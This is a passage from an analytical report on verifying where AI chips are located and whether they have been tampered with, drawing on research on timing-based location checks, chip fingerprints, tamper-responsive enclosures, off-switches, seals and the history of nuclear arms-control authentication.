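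With unique keys and a complete list, an attacker would in most cases have to extract the key from each chip separately. That may be enough to deter a smuggler who expects to gain $10,000 per chip, as in the earlier examples. A state that values each chip at $100,000 could spend much more on extraction, and a laboratory could work through a shipment before the chips were due to answer their first challenge.

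*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) suggests setting a computing task so large that only many chips in the same place could finish it in time. A single cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur would fail, even with a copied key. But chips in Shenzhen could do the work and send back the answer with only 25 milliseconds of extra delay, so the inspector would have to know very precisely how long the task should take chips that are really in Kuala Lumpur. The task would also interrupt the owner's paying work.

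Tehranipoor, a professor at the University of Florida, described to Semiconductor Engineering a system in which neighbouring machines keep checking that they are still near each other. An owner who wanted to move one machine would have to move the whole group, which would make it harder to sell chips a few at a time. But according to Grunewald, some smuggled shipments contain 10,000 chips that go directly into a data centre, and those chips would stay together.

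Representative Foster (2025), in *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, proposed trusted "sentinel" modules that would send the chips cryptographic challenges. A module in the same building could set a very tight time limit for replies. A reply within 10 microseconds must have been signed within 1.5 kilometres of the module, even if the key was copied. However, the owner could move the module along with the chips, so the inspector would need separate evidence that nobody had moved or opened it.

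### When the chip does not answer

As with any other reporting control, a chip's failure to respond is ambiguous. Avellar and Grunewald note that delay-based checks can't reveal a diversion during shipping, because chips respond only after someone installs and connects them. Even then, a data centre's firewall will usually block the challenges until the owner changes its settings.

Honest chips will also fail sometimes. If the limit passes 99.9 per cent of honest replies, an honest chip that replies every hour will fail about nine times a year. In simulations by Rajaraman and colleagues, a rule that permanently disables a chip after one failure disabled 11 of 20 honest chips within 1,000 checks. Their alternative rule suspends a chip only until its next successful check, and flags it for investigation after nine failures in 1,000 checks. It flagged none of the honest chips and every chip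 whose replies had travelled through at least 100 kilometres of fibre.

Similarly, the inspector could look for patterns among silent chips, since a single one may just be broken. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 NVIDIA chips at an American supercomputing centre, where operators replaced about 0.45 per cent a year because of faults. At that rate, an owner of 10,000 chips should lose about 45 a year. An owner who reported 500 dead chips in a year would have to explain the excess, but one who reported 60 probably wouldn't, and so could divert a small number of chips every year by reporting them as dead.

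The inspector can also ask to see a silent chip. Avellar and Grunewald propose choosing serial numbers at random and giving owners 24 to 48 hours to send the matching chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. This check doesn't depend on a key or a network, though the staff would have to recognise replicas and swapped labels. A well-organised smuggler might still return one chip within the deadline, since a flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours. Returning 50 chips from a working cluster through customs would be much harder.

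### What have the tests shown?

The basic method is cheap. In 2024 IAPS estimated that a software system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, using at most several dozen servers. Later estimates are higher. Avellar and Grunewald estimate under $1 million to develop the firmware, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for servers. According to Transformer, the annual figure assumes 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each. Even the highest server estimate, spread over 100,000 chips, is $125 per chip per year, which is very little for chips that cost tens of thousands of dollars each.

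The method also works on existing chips. Developers have demonstrated it on NVIDIA's H100 using servers rented from Google, although Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype "rudimentary". NVIDIA has since built its own version, which one of its officials described as about as accurate as other internet-based location services, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025). That is a modest claim, since most of those services are not designed to resist deception. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rated the method's feasibility as high but its precision as relatively low, and estimated that it would take two to four years to develop.

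Published accuracy depends heavily on the number of servers and their distance from the target. The later *Location Verification for AI Chips* cites experiments that located computers to within 100 kilometres in Europe with 80 servers, and about as precisely in the United States with 450. CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for mandatory location checks, puts the accuracy at about 50 miles (80 kilometres).

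Alpay and Alpay report some of the few location measurements on rented AI chips. For a server with a B200, timings from 168 measuring points around the world gave a location within 44 kilometres of the data centre its provider had named, and ruled out all 11 false locations the researchers tried. For an older V100, the error was up to 270 kilometres because the nearest measuring point was farther away. In an earlier measurement on a machine in Bulgaria, with only 30 points, the tightest circle limiting its possible location had a radius of 3,168 kilometres, and the timings couldn't rule out Reykjavik.

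These results are good enough to tell Malaysia from China, but they come from machines whose owners weren't cheating. Alpay and Alpay tested false claims about where an honest machine was, and used the fibre speed throughout. In the B200 test, the measuring points timed ordinary network replies from the server, not signatures made by the AI chip. The researchers also had to discard one measuring point that reported an impossibly fast reply, probably because its own registered position was wrong. An inspector relying on it would have put the server in the wrong place.

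Gill and colleagues' experiments on ordinary computers and Rajaraman and colleagues' simulations come closest to an adversarial test. In a proper test, a skilled team with some AI chips, a private data centre and a generous budget would try to make chips in one country appear to be in another. The distance limit is as reliable as the physics behind it, but without such a test, nobody knows how much it would cost to extract the key.

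IAPS accepted in 2024 that sophisticated adversaries would probably get around a software system, but still expected it to deter companies that are afraid of being caught and to raise costs for the rest. That seems right for export enforcement, where many smugglers are traders with no laboratory. Such a system is a poor basis for a treaty, because the other side would most want to check a state that could extract the chips' keys.

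### Recognising a chip by its physical quirks

Tee and Happel propose identifying the chip by its physical characteristics instead of a stored key. Manufacturing leaves tiny differences between any two chips of the same model. These differences affect how quickly each part of a chip responds, and software can measure the response times and use them as a fingerprint.

Their program makes the many processing units in an AI chip race to read a shared counter and increase it by one. The value each unit reads shows its place in the order. Over many rounds, the finishing orders form a pattern that differs from chip to chip. A random number, the seed, determines which part of each unit competes and how long it waits before starting, so every seed gives a different pattern.

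Before selling a chip, the manufacturer would run the program with many seeds and record the patterns. Later the inspector would send one of these seeds as the challenge, time the reply and compare the pattern with the record. The inspector could use each seed only once, because an owner could store the reply and send it again.

Tee and Happel tried this on 24 NVIDIA H200 chips rented through a cloud service. They ran the program ten times with each of two seeds on each chip, for 480 runs in all. They used eight of every ten runs as the record and the other two as the test. A single test run identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time. Taking the better match from two runs raised this to 100 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval: 98.5 to 100 per cent).

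This is an encouraging result for a first attempt, but the sample is small. If the true error rate were 1.5 per cent, the worst case within that interval, one round of checks on 10,000 genuine chips would produce 150 false alarms. Chips also get harder to tell apart as more are added, because some will resemble each other more closely. Tee and Happel haven't yet established whether the patterns survive transport, restarts and changes in temperature. If the inspector has to accept some drift, a forger doesn't need to match the record as closely.

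Alpay and Alpay measured a different kind of fingerprint, the time each processing unit takes to reach various parts of the chip's memory. It barely changed during six hours at full load. It distinguished two chips with 100 per cent accuracy, but they were different models, so the result is little evidence that the method could tell apart thousands of identical products. The fingerprint is also meant to stay the same from one check to the next, which makes it easier for an owner to record and replay, something Tee and Happel's seeds are meant to prevent.

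Timing is a more serious problem. Tee and Happel's program takes about 2.9 seconds to run, and moving a chip from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen adds only about 25 milliseconds to a reply sent by fibre. An owner who made the program run 1 per cent faster, for instance by raising the chip's clock speed, would hide the whole move. Tee and Happel recognise this risk. To prevent it, the program would have to run in much less time, or its running time would have to be extremely predictable on hardware that the owner controls.

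The same reply has to prove both the chip's distance and its identity. Suppose the inspector instead used a quick signature to measure distance and a slower fingerprint to confirm identity. A computer in Kuala Lumpur with a stolen key could supply the signature, and the real chip in Shenzhen would have plenty of time to send the fingerprint.

Fingerprints still require secrecy, because anyone who stole the inspector's records could answer the recorded challenges without having the chips. One theft could compromise every chip on file. Creating the records would also take the manufacturer about seven hours per chip, since one check a day for three years needs 1,095 seeds, and each seed needs eight runs of 2.9 seconds.

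A convincing adversarial test would give the attackers the full program, a supply of chips and the recorded patterns of other chips. They would try to speed up the program and to predict a chip's answer to a new seed without using the chip. Machine-learning models trained on recorded answers have made such predictions for some earlier circuits designed to act as physical fingerprints. The inspectors would receive genuine and forged replies in random order, from chips at different temperatures and ages, and would have to tell them apart within a fixed time limit. Tee and Happel expect this to take several rounds of attack and redesign, and they expect inside knowledge of how the chips work to help a great deal.

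They also suggest developing many different fingerprinting programs and keeping some in reserve, so that an owner who had defeated the known ones could not be sure which program would come next. But the manufacturer would have to run the reserve programs on every chip before selling it, since the inspector needs a record to compare with. To record chips already in use, inspectors would need access to them and would have to be sure which chip they were recording.

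## Can an AI chip be built so that tampering disables it or leaves a trace?

Attestation, location checks and licences all fail if the owner can get inside the chip unnoticed. Banks have long used small computers that erase their keys when somebody breaks in, and several researchers want to protect AI chips in a similar way. AI chips are harder to protect, partly because they give off about 50 times as much heat as these small computers. Owners of AI chips also want the computing power and may not care if the keys disappear. A cheaper alternative is to let the owner break in but make sure an inspector can tell.

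### Modules that erase their keys

A typical hardware security module, the kind of sealed device in which banks keep their cryptographic keys, has a mesh of fine wires around its electronics. A battery-powered circuit constantly measures the mesh. If a drill or probe cuts a wire or joins two together, the reading changes and the circuit erases the keys.

IBM's 4758 module was the first product to reach the top level of the US government's FIPS standard. According to Tech Monitor, IBM said the module erased its secrets when it sensed penetration, radiation, abnormal voltage, or excessive heat or cold. NIST's *Certificate #3410* shows that a successor, the 4768, also reached the top level.

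These enclosures have a good public record. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, counted four devices on sale with the top rating, from IBM and Private Machines, and knew of no public break of any of them. The Cambridge researchers who took keys from the 4758 in 2001 exploited its banking software, not its enclosure. This record is weak evidence, though, because few people get the chance to attack such a module. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures. An arms inspector most needs to know how much it would cost a state to defeat each additional device, which they find hard to estimate.

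Erasing keys when someone tampers with the hardware protects a bank because the keys are what a thief wants. An AI chip that loses its keys can no longer sign reports, but it may still compute. If the control only reports on the chip, a break-in that triggers erasure makes the signed reports stop, and the inspector has to work out why. To stop the chip from working, the enclosure must erase something the chip needs to start up or damage the chip itself.

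### Keys made from manufacturing differences

A physical unclonable function, or PUF, makes a key out of manufacturing differences like those in Tee and Happel's fingerprints. In the common SRAM type, each memory cell tends to settle at 0 or 1 when the power comes on, depending on slight imbalances in its transistors. The chip turns the resulting pattern of 0s and 1s into a key whenever it needs one, so there is no stored key for a thief to read while the power is off.

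Physically unclonable functions (PUFs) have been cloned, despite their name. In *Cloning Physically Unclonable Functions* (2013), Helfmeier and colleagues used a focused ion beam to alter a second chip so that it gave the same response as the first. An SRAM PUF also protects only the key, and O'Gara and colleagues point out that it doesn't stop someone from tampering with the rest of the chip.

With a PUF in the enclosure, the device measures the enclosure's electrical properties and derives its key from them. Drilling a hole changes the measurements, so the device can no longer produce the key or decrypt whatever the key protects. This works even if the power was off during the drilling, because the device measures the enclosure again at the next start. For *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (2019), Immler and colleagues made such covers from ordinary flexible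 circuit board, measured 115 of them, and tested the design under physical attacks and changes in the environment. They aimed for protection comparable to FIPS Level 3, the second-highest level.

Petrie and Aarne describe two weaknesses. Deriving the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks on a running chip, so the enclosure also needs sensors that react in milliseconds. The key also has to protect something the owner can't replace. If it protects firmware that is the same on every chip, one employee of the manufacturer could leak a copy and cause a class break, in which attackers can unlock every chip without an expensive attack on each one.

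### The FlexHEG design

The best-known proposal for AI chips is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. An early version, *flex HEGs memo* (2024), called for a mesh to detect intrusion and a clock protected against tampering. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues developed the idea for ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research.

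The design puts the AI chip, its memory and a second, much smaller chip called the guarantee processor inside a secure enclosure. In the strongest version, the guarantee processor controls an "interlock" on the only path for data and instructions to enter or leave. It can inspect what passes through, block work that breaks an agreed rule, and sign statements about what the AI chip has done. It also encrypts outgoing data so only approved recipients can read it. If those recipients are other guarantee processors, the system can identify which chips are working together.

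A circuit monitors the enclosure and, when it detects an intrusion, erases the secrets on both chips, including the key for signing statements. It can also disable the AI chip permanently, for example by blowing many microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues keep this circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

The data path matters for counting the computation behind a large model because chips pass results back and forth, and the same work can be counted twice. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back with a total of 3,000. If the first chip added that total to its own 2,000, it would report 5,000 operations instead of 3,000. In the scheme Petrie and Aarne describe, each guarantee processor keeps a separate count for every chip that contributed and sends the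 whole list with the data. For a million chips, the list takes up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data such chips normally exchange.

An owner could still try to disguise the result of one training run as fresh data for the next. Petrie and Aarne suggest having an auditor vouch for outside data, or making the owner wait before using it. They calculate that with a cap of 10^26 operations per run and a three-month delay between runs, reaching 10^27 operations would take at least 30 months.

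The guarantee processor can be fairly weak. With about 1/192 of the computing power of an NVIDIA Blackwell chip, it could repeat the work of one of the chip's 192 processing units and compare the answers. Encryption is more demanding, and how much work it takes depends on what is inside the enclosure. For an H100, Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting traffic to the rest of the server and the wider network would take work equal to about 0.5 per cent of the chip's capacity. Encrypting the fast links between neighbouring chips would take about 3 per cent, and encrypting traffic between the chip and its memory about 11 per cent. This favours keeping the memory inside the enclosure, where its traffic would not need encryption.

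Petrie and Aarne estimate that AI chips with built-in FlexHEG would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace other chips in frontier AI development, counting from when the manufacturer starts work. If work started at the end of 2026, this would happen between 2030 and 2034. As a faster route, they suggest replacing the network card, which connects a server's AI chips to the rest of the cluster. But traffic between chips in the same server doesn't pass through this card, so the enclosure would have to surround the whole server.

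### Off-switches spread across the chip

James Petrie has also proposed a control that doesn't need an enclosure. His first version, in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), used firmware to disable any chip that lacked a valid licence. It could have worked within a year on existing chips with the right security features, which the H100 appears to have. But an attacker might need to defeat only one mechanism.

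*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes putting thousands of security blocks on a chip, each of which checks for a licence. Each block starts with an allowance of zero when the chip powers up. It generates a random number, which the owner passes to the licensing authority. The authority signs a licence valid only for that number. If the signature is valid, the block increases its allowance, then subtracts one for every operation it permits. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its small part of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or sending data down one of two paths.

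Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100. A block's random-number generator needs only about 70 transistors, and nearly all the rest check signatures. The paper also recommends mixing several kinds of block, including some that use different cryptography or none, so that a mathematical breakthrough would not defeat them all.

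Ansari notes that FlexHEG concentrates its protection in one place, which is easier to harden but creates a single point of failure, while the off-switch blocks are spread across the chip with no barrier around them. FlexHEG can also check what a chip is doing. The basic off-switch only checks whether the chip is authorised to run, so an owner with a valid licence could train a forbidden model. However, the off-switch blocks need no mesh or battery and don't interfere with cooling.

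The blocks' greatest weakness is the authority's signing key, which is kept outside the chip. A thief who stole the key could license every chip that accepts it. The paper suggests using different keys for different batches and requiring several parties to cooperate to issue a licence. The blocks also have to send out random numbers, which may worry the owner of a data centre that is cut off from the internet for security. The paper estimates about 10 kilobytes of data, but 10,000 blocks that each produced a 128-bit number would send 160 kilobytes per chip. Random numbers look just like encrypted data, so an owner who distrusted the chip would struggle to rule out that they contained stolen secrets.

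### Heat, batteries and repairs

Heat is the main obstacle to wrapping an AI chip in a tamper-detecting enclosure like that of a bank's security module. One such module, the IBM 4769, draws at most about 23 watts, according to IBM's manual. NVIDIA's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts from roughly 16 square centimetres of silicon. If the enclosure passed between the chip and its cooler, all this heat would have to go through it. A plastic film a tenth of a millimetre thick, similar to the base of a flexible circuit board, would need a temperature difference of about 375 degrees Celsius between its two sides to carry that much heat. The same film would need a difference of about 1 degree to carry the IBM module's 23 watts spread over 100 square centimetres.

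The enclosure must let the chip's heat escape, so either the material over the chip has to be very thin and conduct heat well, or the enclosure has to surround the cooler too. If it surrounds the cooler, air cooling requires holes, and an attacker could push a probe through one. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the holes with metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path inside, and using radio waves to detect changes in its shape. For liquid cooling, they suggest a closed loop inside the enclosure that passes its heat to a second loop outside, so that no coolant crosses the boundary, though the extra step makes cooling less efficient.

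Sensors also need power while the chip is in transit. O'Gara and colleagues suggest supplying it throughout the journey, much as shippers keep vaccines cold. IBM's module has its own batteries, and its manual limits shipping temperatures to between −34°C and 60°C. If a battery dies in a warehouse, inspectors can't tell from the enclosure afterwards whether someone broke in. The safe rule is to treat a dead battery as an intrusion, but the buyer could then lose a truckload of chips to a shipping delay. An enclosure PUF needs no battery, but it gives an attacker unlimited time to work on the device while it is switched off.

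Repairs are easiest if each enclosure holds one chip, because the owner can throw away the whole unit when it fails. Larger enclosures are easier to build, but more can go wrong inside them. At the replacement rate in the supercomputing study that Avellar and Grunewald cite, about 0.45 per cent a year, the chance of at least one failure in three years is:

| Chips in one enclosure | Chance of at least one failure |
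|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3% |
| 8 (a typical server) | 10% |
| 72 (a large rack) | 62% |

Spare chips would solve much of this problem. A rack of 75 chips that needed only 72 working would have about a 2 per cent chance of running short within three years. But power supplies, pumps and cables also fail, so designers would have to put these outside the enclosure or duplicate them. Petrie and Aarne add that spares work better in racks where every chip connects to central switches than in a grid such as Google's, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between the others.

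### False alarms

An enclosure that destroys its chip must almost never do so by mistake. If each enclosure has one false alarm per 1,000 years on average and each chip costs $30,000, an owner with 10,000 enclosures would lose ten chips a year, worth $300,000. That is tolerable compared with the 45 chips that would fail that year for other reasons. At one false alarm per 100 years, the owner would lose 100 chips a year, worth $3 million, and false alarms would interrupt a training run using the whole cluster about every four days.

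Petrie and Aarne recommend a network of sensors that can each trigger the response independently, so that an attacker can't succeed by disabling just one. This makes false alarms more likely. If any of ten sensors can destroy the chip, and each has a false alarm once in 1,000 years, the enclosure will have one about every 100 years. Requiring two sensors to agree would prevent most false alarms, but an attacker could then set off one sensor without triggering the response.

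False alarms also help attackers hide. If an inspector expects ten a year, two or three more won't stand out, and a patient owner could use those extra chips to practise tampering. A milder response, such as erasing the keys and waiting for an inspector, does less harm when the alarm is false. The manufacturer could then restore an honest owner's chip, provided someone trustworthy examined it first.

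### Can the host check the design?

A host has reason to fear equipment that can destroy its chips. Petrie and colleagues want the whole FlexHEG design to be open source, so that anyone can look for a hidden switch. However, Petrie and Aarne note that makers of high-security modules publish little about their defences, because physical security still depends partly on attackers not knowing what is there. Publishing the position of every sensor would help attackers as well as auditors.

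An open design also doesn't prove that the factory followed it. Auditors could scan randomly chosen chips and compare them with the published plans, but scanning may ruin a chip and can't guarantee that the unscanned ones match. Petrie and Aarne also suggest using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and acting only when two agree. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the available methods for checking a chip's production and found that none gives enough protection on its own.

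For this reason, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), propose monitoring the cables that enter and leave a data centre instead of relying on a jointly trusted chip. Optical splitters, simple pieces of glass with no processor, would let each side watch what the other's equipment sends. People would still need to guard the building, because a hidden cable would bypass the monitoring.

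A FlexHEG chip that works exactly as specified still gives outsiders some power over its owner. Nobody can trigger the intrusion response remotely, but the guarantee processor may require new firmware every three months and block the chip without it. Whoever approves the firmware can therefore stop the chip by withholding approval. Petrie and Aarne propose that several parties share this authority. If four of five states had to approve each update, no single state could force or block a change, but any two could shut down every chip by refusing to sign.

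### What have the tests shown?

Researchers have tested several of the parts separately. Petrie and Aarne mention a FlexHEG prototype that monitors a chip's power use in fine detail. In *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2022), Staat and colleagues sent radio waves through the inside of a running server and watched for changes in the echoes. Over ten days, the system reliably detected a 1-millimetre-thick needle pushed 4 centimetres into the case. Server cases have ventilation holes, so the result is encouraging for equipment that needs airflow to stay cool. Petrie and Aarne caution that the tests used only metal probes.

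*Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, a 2025 conference talk, described attempts to destroy an older NVIDIA chip with small explosive charges. Of eight set-ups, three left the chip intact or gave an unclear result. The talk called the method suitable for immediate deployment, which seems premature. The tests covered only the destruction, with no sensor to trigger it, and the talk left it to future work to certify containers as safe enough to ship and handle without a licence.

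The company TamperSec says in a job advertisement that it is developing enclosures for AI hardware that prevent nanometre-scale alterations, but the advertisement gives no test results. In April 2026, Ansari classed both FlexHEG and embedded off-switches as being at the research stage. A persuasive test would involve shipping chips in complete enclosures, running them at full power for a year to count false alarms, and then giving several to a well-equipped team of attackers.

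Commercial demand may speed this up. AI developers want to stop thieves from copying their models, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for AI chips that protect a model even under physical attack. An enclosure that meets this demand would solve many of the same problems with heat and repair. But because it would protect the owner's secrets from outsiders, its maker might reasonably let the owner open it or switch it off. An inspector would need a version that the owner can't open or switch off.

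### Seals and the people who check them

Tamper-evident seals avoid most of these difficulties. A seal on a server's case can be a loop of wire or optical fibre, which doesn't block the cooling or destroy anything by mistake. Its reliability depends on whether someone can open it and then repair or replace it without the inspector noticing.

Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, has done the best-known tests. *Vulnerability Assessment of Security Seals* (Johnston and Garcia, 1997) covered 94 seal designs, both simple and electronic. Most were in wide use, some for critical purposes. The team defeated all 94 with quick, cheap, low-tech methods, and a seal's price was a poor guide to its security. Later tests of more than 200 designs had similar results. One practised person could usually defeat a seal within minutes.

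Despite this, Johnston and Garcia thought that small, inexpensive changes to the seals, or to how people used them, would greatly improve many of the designs. Many attacks leave signs that an inspector can find after some practice with real examples of tampered seals. An inspector who only checks that the seal is closed and the number is right will miss them.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, has built its procedures around this problem. Its *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011) describes a metal seal about the size of a coin. Before issuing one, the agency records the unique marks on its inner surfaces. An inspector later removes the seal and returns it to headquarters, where specialists open it and compare the marks with the record. A forger would have to reproduce details that can't be seen from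 the outside. For on-the-spot checks, the agency uses fibre-optic seals, whose cut fibres form a random pattern that an inspector can photograph and compare. Electronic seals send light through a fibre loop and record when anyone opens it, so they suit containers the operator has to open between inspections.

The IAEA uses two independent methods to monitor some material that would be hard to measure again, such as spent fuel in sealed storage. The methods, for example a seal and a camera, are chosen so that one failure or trick won't defeat both. Petrie and Aarne suggest combining seals and cameras in the same way in data centres, most of which already have cameras.

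An inspector also has to be able to see the seal. Entrust's *Physical Security*, a manual for a line of security modules, describes a unit whose electronics sit in hard resin. Tampering would leave marks on the resin, but according to the manual these don't count as tamper evidence, because a sealed case hides the resin.

The chance of detecting tampering depends heavily on how well inspectors recognise it. Suppose a host has opened 100 of its 1,250 sealed servers, and an inspector examines 60 at random. About five of those will have been opened. If the inspector recognises half of the tampered seals, the chance of catching at least one is about 91 per cent. If the inspector recognises only one in 20, the chance falls to 21 per cent, and the inspector would have to examine about 600 seals to bring it back to 91 per cent.

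A seal's reliability depends largely on how well it is inspected, but the seal itself limits what inspection can detect, because even a well-trained inspector cannot distinguish a perfect copy from the original. An enclosure PUF partly avoids the dependence on human inspection, because the device measures its own enclosure and can report the result remotely. That would be valuable for exported chips, which no inspector may ever visit. However, the inspector then has to trust the measuring circuit, which is in the owner's possession.

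### Prevention or evidence?

Seals that reveal tampering are cheaper to develop than a mechanism that disables the chip. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing seals and cameras to AI data centres would take two to ten person-years of work and could produce something usable within one to three years. They estimate that a serious effort to develop all of FlexHEG would cost $10 million to $100 million. Seals cost more once in use, because they require repeated visits by inspectors.

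An enclosure that destroys the chip when someone tampers with it deters attackers by making failed attempts expensive. If an attacker succeeds with a fraction s of the chips and ruins the rest, each success ruins an average of (1 − s) / s chips. At $30,000 per chip, a smuggler who would gain $10,000 from each bypass loses money if s is below 75 per cent, so the enclosure only has to defeat slightly more than one attempt in four. A state that values each bypassed chip at $100,000 would lose money only if s were below about 23 per cent. These figures leave out the cost of the work itself, and s will rise as the attacker gains experience.

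This cost per attempt matters because physical work on thousands of devices is plausible. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from 2023 of assembly lines that took apart consumer graphics cards and rebuilt them for AI data centres. Those workers had no enclosure to get through, and a failed attempt cost them one fairly cheap card.

How much an attacker minds being caught matters as much as skill. O'Gara and colleagues use a scale with three settings. In the mildest, attackers spend little and badly want to avoid discovery, as a cloud company with a reputation to protect might. Ordinary seals and signed firmware are probably enough there. In the middle setting, attackers will spend heavily but still want to stay hidden, like a state secretly breaking a treaty. Good seals suit this case well because the state has to defeat many of them without a single visible mistake.

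Seals don't help in the third setting, open defiance. Once a smuggled chip reaches Shenzhen, its new owner can cut the seal. A government that withdraws from a treaty can remove the seals from every server in a day, and inspectors will learn only what it has already announced. Stopping either of them requires a chip that disables itself or won't run without a licence.

Such a chip would work best against smugglers and private companies, because they have to make a profit and usually lack a state's laboratories. The case for using one against states is weaker. Petrie and Aarne expect states to be able to defeat the best enclosures available today, and a state that has openly left a treaty can destroy as many chips as it likes while learning how.

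For that reason, some recent proposals treat the chip's defences as one layer among several. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* would use guards, access controls and wiring inspections rather than relying on PUFs, seals or signing keys alone. In a 2025 talk, *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne proposed linking the chips' attestations to tamper-evident cameras and records of who entered the building. An owner who wanted to open a server in secret would then have to falsify the attestations, the camera footage and the entry records for the same few hours.

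## How do arms inspectors come to trust equipment in the other side's hands?

Nuclear inspectors had to rely on equipment in an adversary's hands decades before anyone proposed controls for AI chips. In the late 1970s, governments were negotiating further limits on underground nuclear tests. Seismometers can detect underground explosions, but to detect small ones they must be near the test site, inside the country that might be cheating. Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, built an unattended seismic station for this purpose in less than 18 months. It then had to find a way for both sides to trust the station.

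### Simmons's test-ban problem

The physical protection was fairly simple. Anderson explains in *Security Engineering* that engineers put the seismometers in a steel tube, lowered the tube into a drill hole and filled the hole with concrete. If anyone tried to dig the package out, the seismometers would probably record the vibrations.

The data were harder to protect because the host had access to them before they reached the inspector. The inspector had to know that the readings came from the sensor, that nobody had altered them, and that the host wasn't replaying a quiet day's readings to hide a test. The host had to know that the package was sending only seismic readings, and no secrets from a military site.

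Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, explained why ordinary authentication couldn't satisfy both the host and the inspector. The usual methods relied on one secret key shared by the sensor and the inspector. The host needed this key to read the outgoing messages, but could also use it to forge readings that the inspector would accept. The inspector could hand over each key after the message had been sent, but that would be too late for the host to stop a leak.

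A secret key with a matching public key solves this. The sensor encrypts each message with the secret key, and the host reads it with the public key before forwarding it. In one of Simmons's examples, a genuine message has 48 bits of data followed by 16 zeros. If the host makes up an encrypted message at random, it has a 1 in 65,536 chance of decrypting to something that ends in 16 zeros.

This still allows false accusations. If the inspector's side kept a copy of the sensor's key, it could forge evidence of a nuclear test, and a host caught testing could claim that it had done so. Either side could also disown a signed message by saying that the official responsible for it had defected. Anderson reports that the package therefore had to generate its own keys after both sides had sealed it.

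Gustavus Simmons, who worked on the problem at Sandia for years, gave a fuller answer in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988). He chained together two or more authentication systems, so that each party had to trust only the part it had supplied. Suppose the host, the inspector and a neutral country each put a signing unit in the package. A forger would need all three secret keys, so even two of the parties working together couldn't fake a reading. If one party published its own key to cast doubt on the record, the other two signatures would still be valid. An outside arbiter could check them, and nobody would have to keep any of the data secret.

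Simmons considered this a complete technical solution, but he assumed that the sensor worked and looked only at ways of manipulating its data. Signatures don't help if the host can fool the sensor itself. That risk is small for a seismometer set in concrete but much larger for an instrument that the host stores and handles between inspections.

Signed data are now a normal part of test-ban monitoring. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* recommended public-key authentication for the treaty's international network of sensors. According to *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations*, a station must authenticate its data to be certified.

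### A message hidden in the signature

The host also has to worry that the signatures could leak information. In 1978 the United States was considering a plan to move 100 Minuteman missiles around a field of 1,000 silos, so that a Soviet first strike would have to destroy all 1,000. To prove there were no more than 100 missiles, each silo would contain a Soviet sensor that reported one signed bit, meaning "missile" or "no missile". The reports would pass through an American facility and had to reach Moscow without revealing which silos were full. Ten extra bits in a signature would be enough to identify a silo, because ten bits can take 1,024 values.

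*The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) recounts the discovery that the signatures could carry hidden bits identifying the silo. Some signature methods use a new random number each time, so the same message has many valid signatures. The sensor's makers could agree on a code in advance and use the choice of signature to identify the silo. The Americans would check the message, find nothing wrong and pass it on. Simmons had shown that detecting such a channel could be as hard as breaking the cipher.

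The United States never carried out the plan. Anderson's remedy for the hidden channel is a signature method that leaves the signer no random choice, such as RSA. The proposed off-switch blocks for AI chips send out random numbers, which raise the same suspicion of a hidden channel.

### Authentication and certification

In arms control, authentication means more than checking a signature. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) uses the word for the process by which the inspector becomes confident that an instrument reports the true state of the item it measures. Certification is the process by which the host becomes confident that the instrument won't reveal secrets. The host must also be sure that the instrument is safe to use near a nuclear weapon.

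*Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes how inspectors checked equipment that the other side had held under New START, the US-Russian treaty that expired in February 2026. Inspectors who used their own equipment had to send it to the host country 30 days in advance. The host could spend eight hours examining it and partly take it apart while the inspectors watched, and it stored the equipment between inspections. The inspectors mostly checked that the detector responded to a known radioactive source. These weak checks were tolerable because the instruments were simple neutron counters, which inspectors used mainly to confirm that an object was not nuclear.

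MacArthur and colleagues say that protecting the host's secrets and assuring the inspector that the instrument can be trusted are each fairly straightforward alone. A host can protect its secrets by building the instrument and never letting the inspector look inside, but then the inspector has little reason to believe the result. An inspector who builds the instrument and takes it home afterwards can check it for tampering, but might also learn details of a warhead's design. Each side wants to be the last to examine the instrument in private, because whoever has it last could alter it.

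### Information barriers and hidden switches

The conflict is worst when the inspector needs to confirm that an object is a real warhead. Past treaties between the United States and Russia mostly avoided this problem by counting missiles and bombers. If a future treaty required the destruction of warheads, a host could dismantle convincing fakes and hide the real ones. Measuring an object's radiation would expose a fake, but it would also reveal secret details of a real warhead's design.

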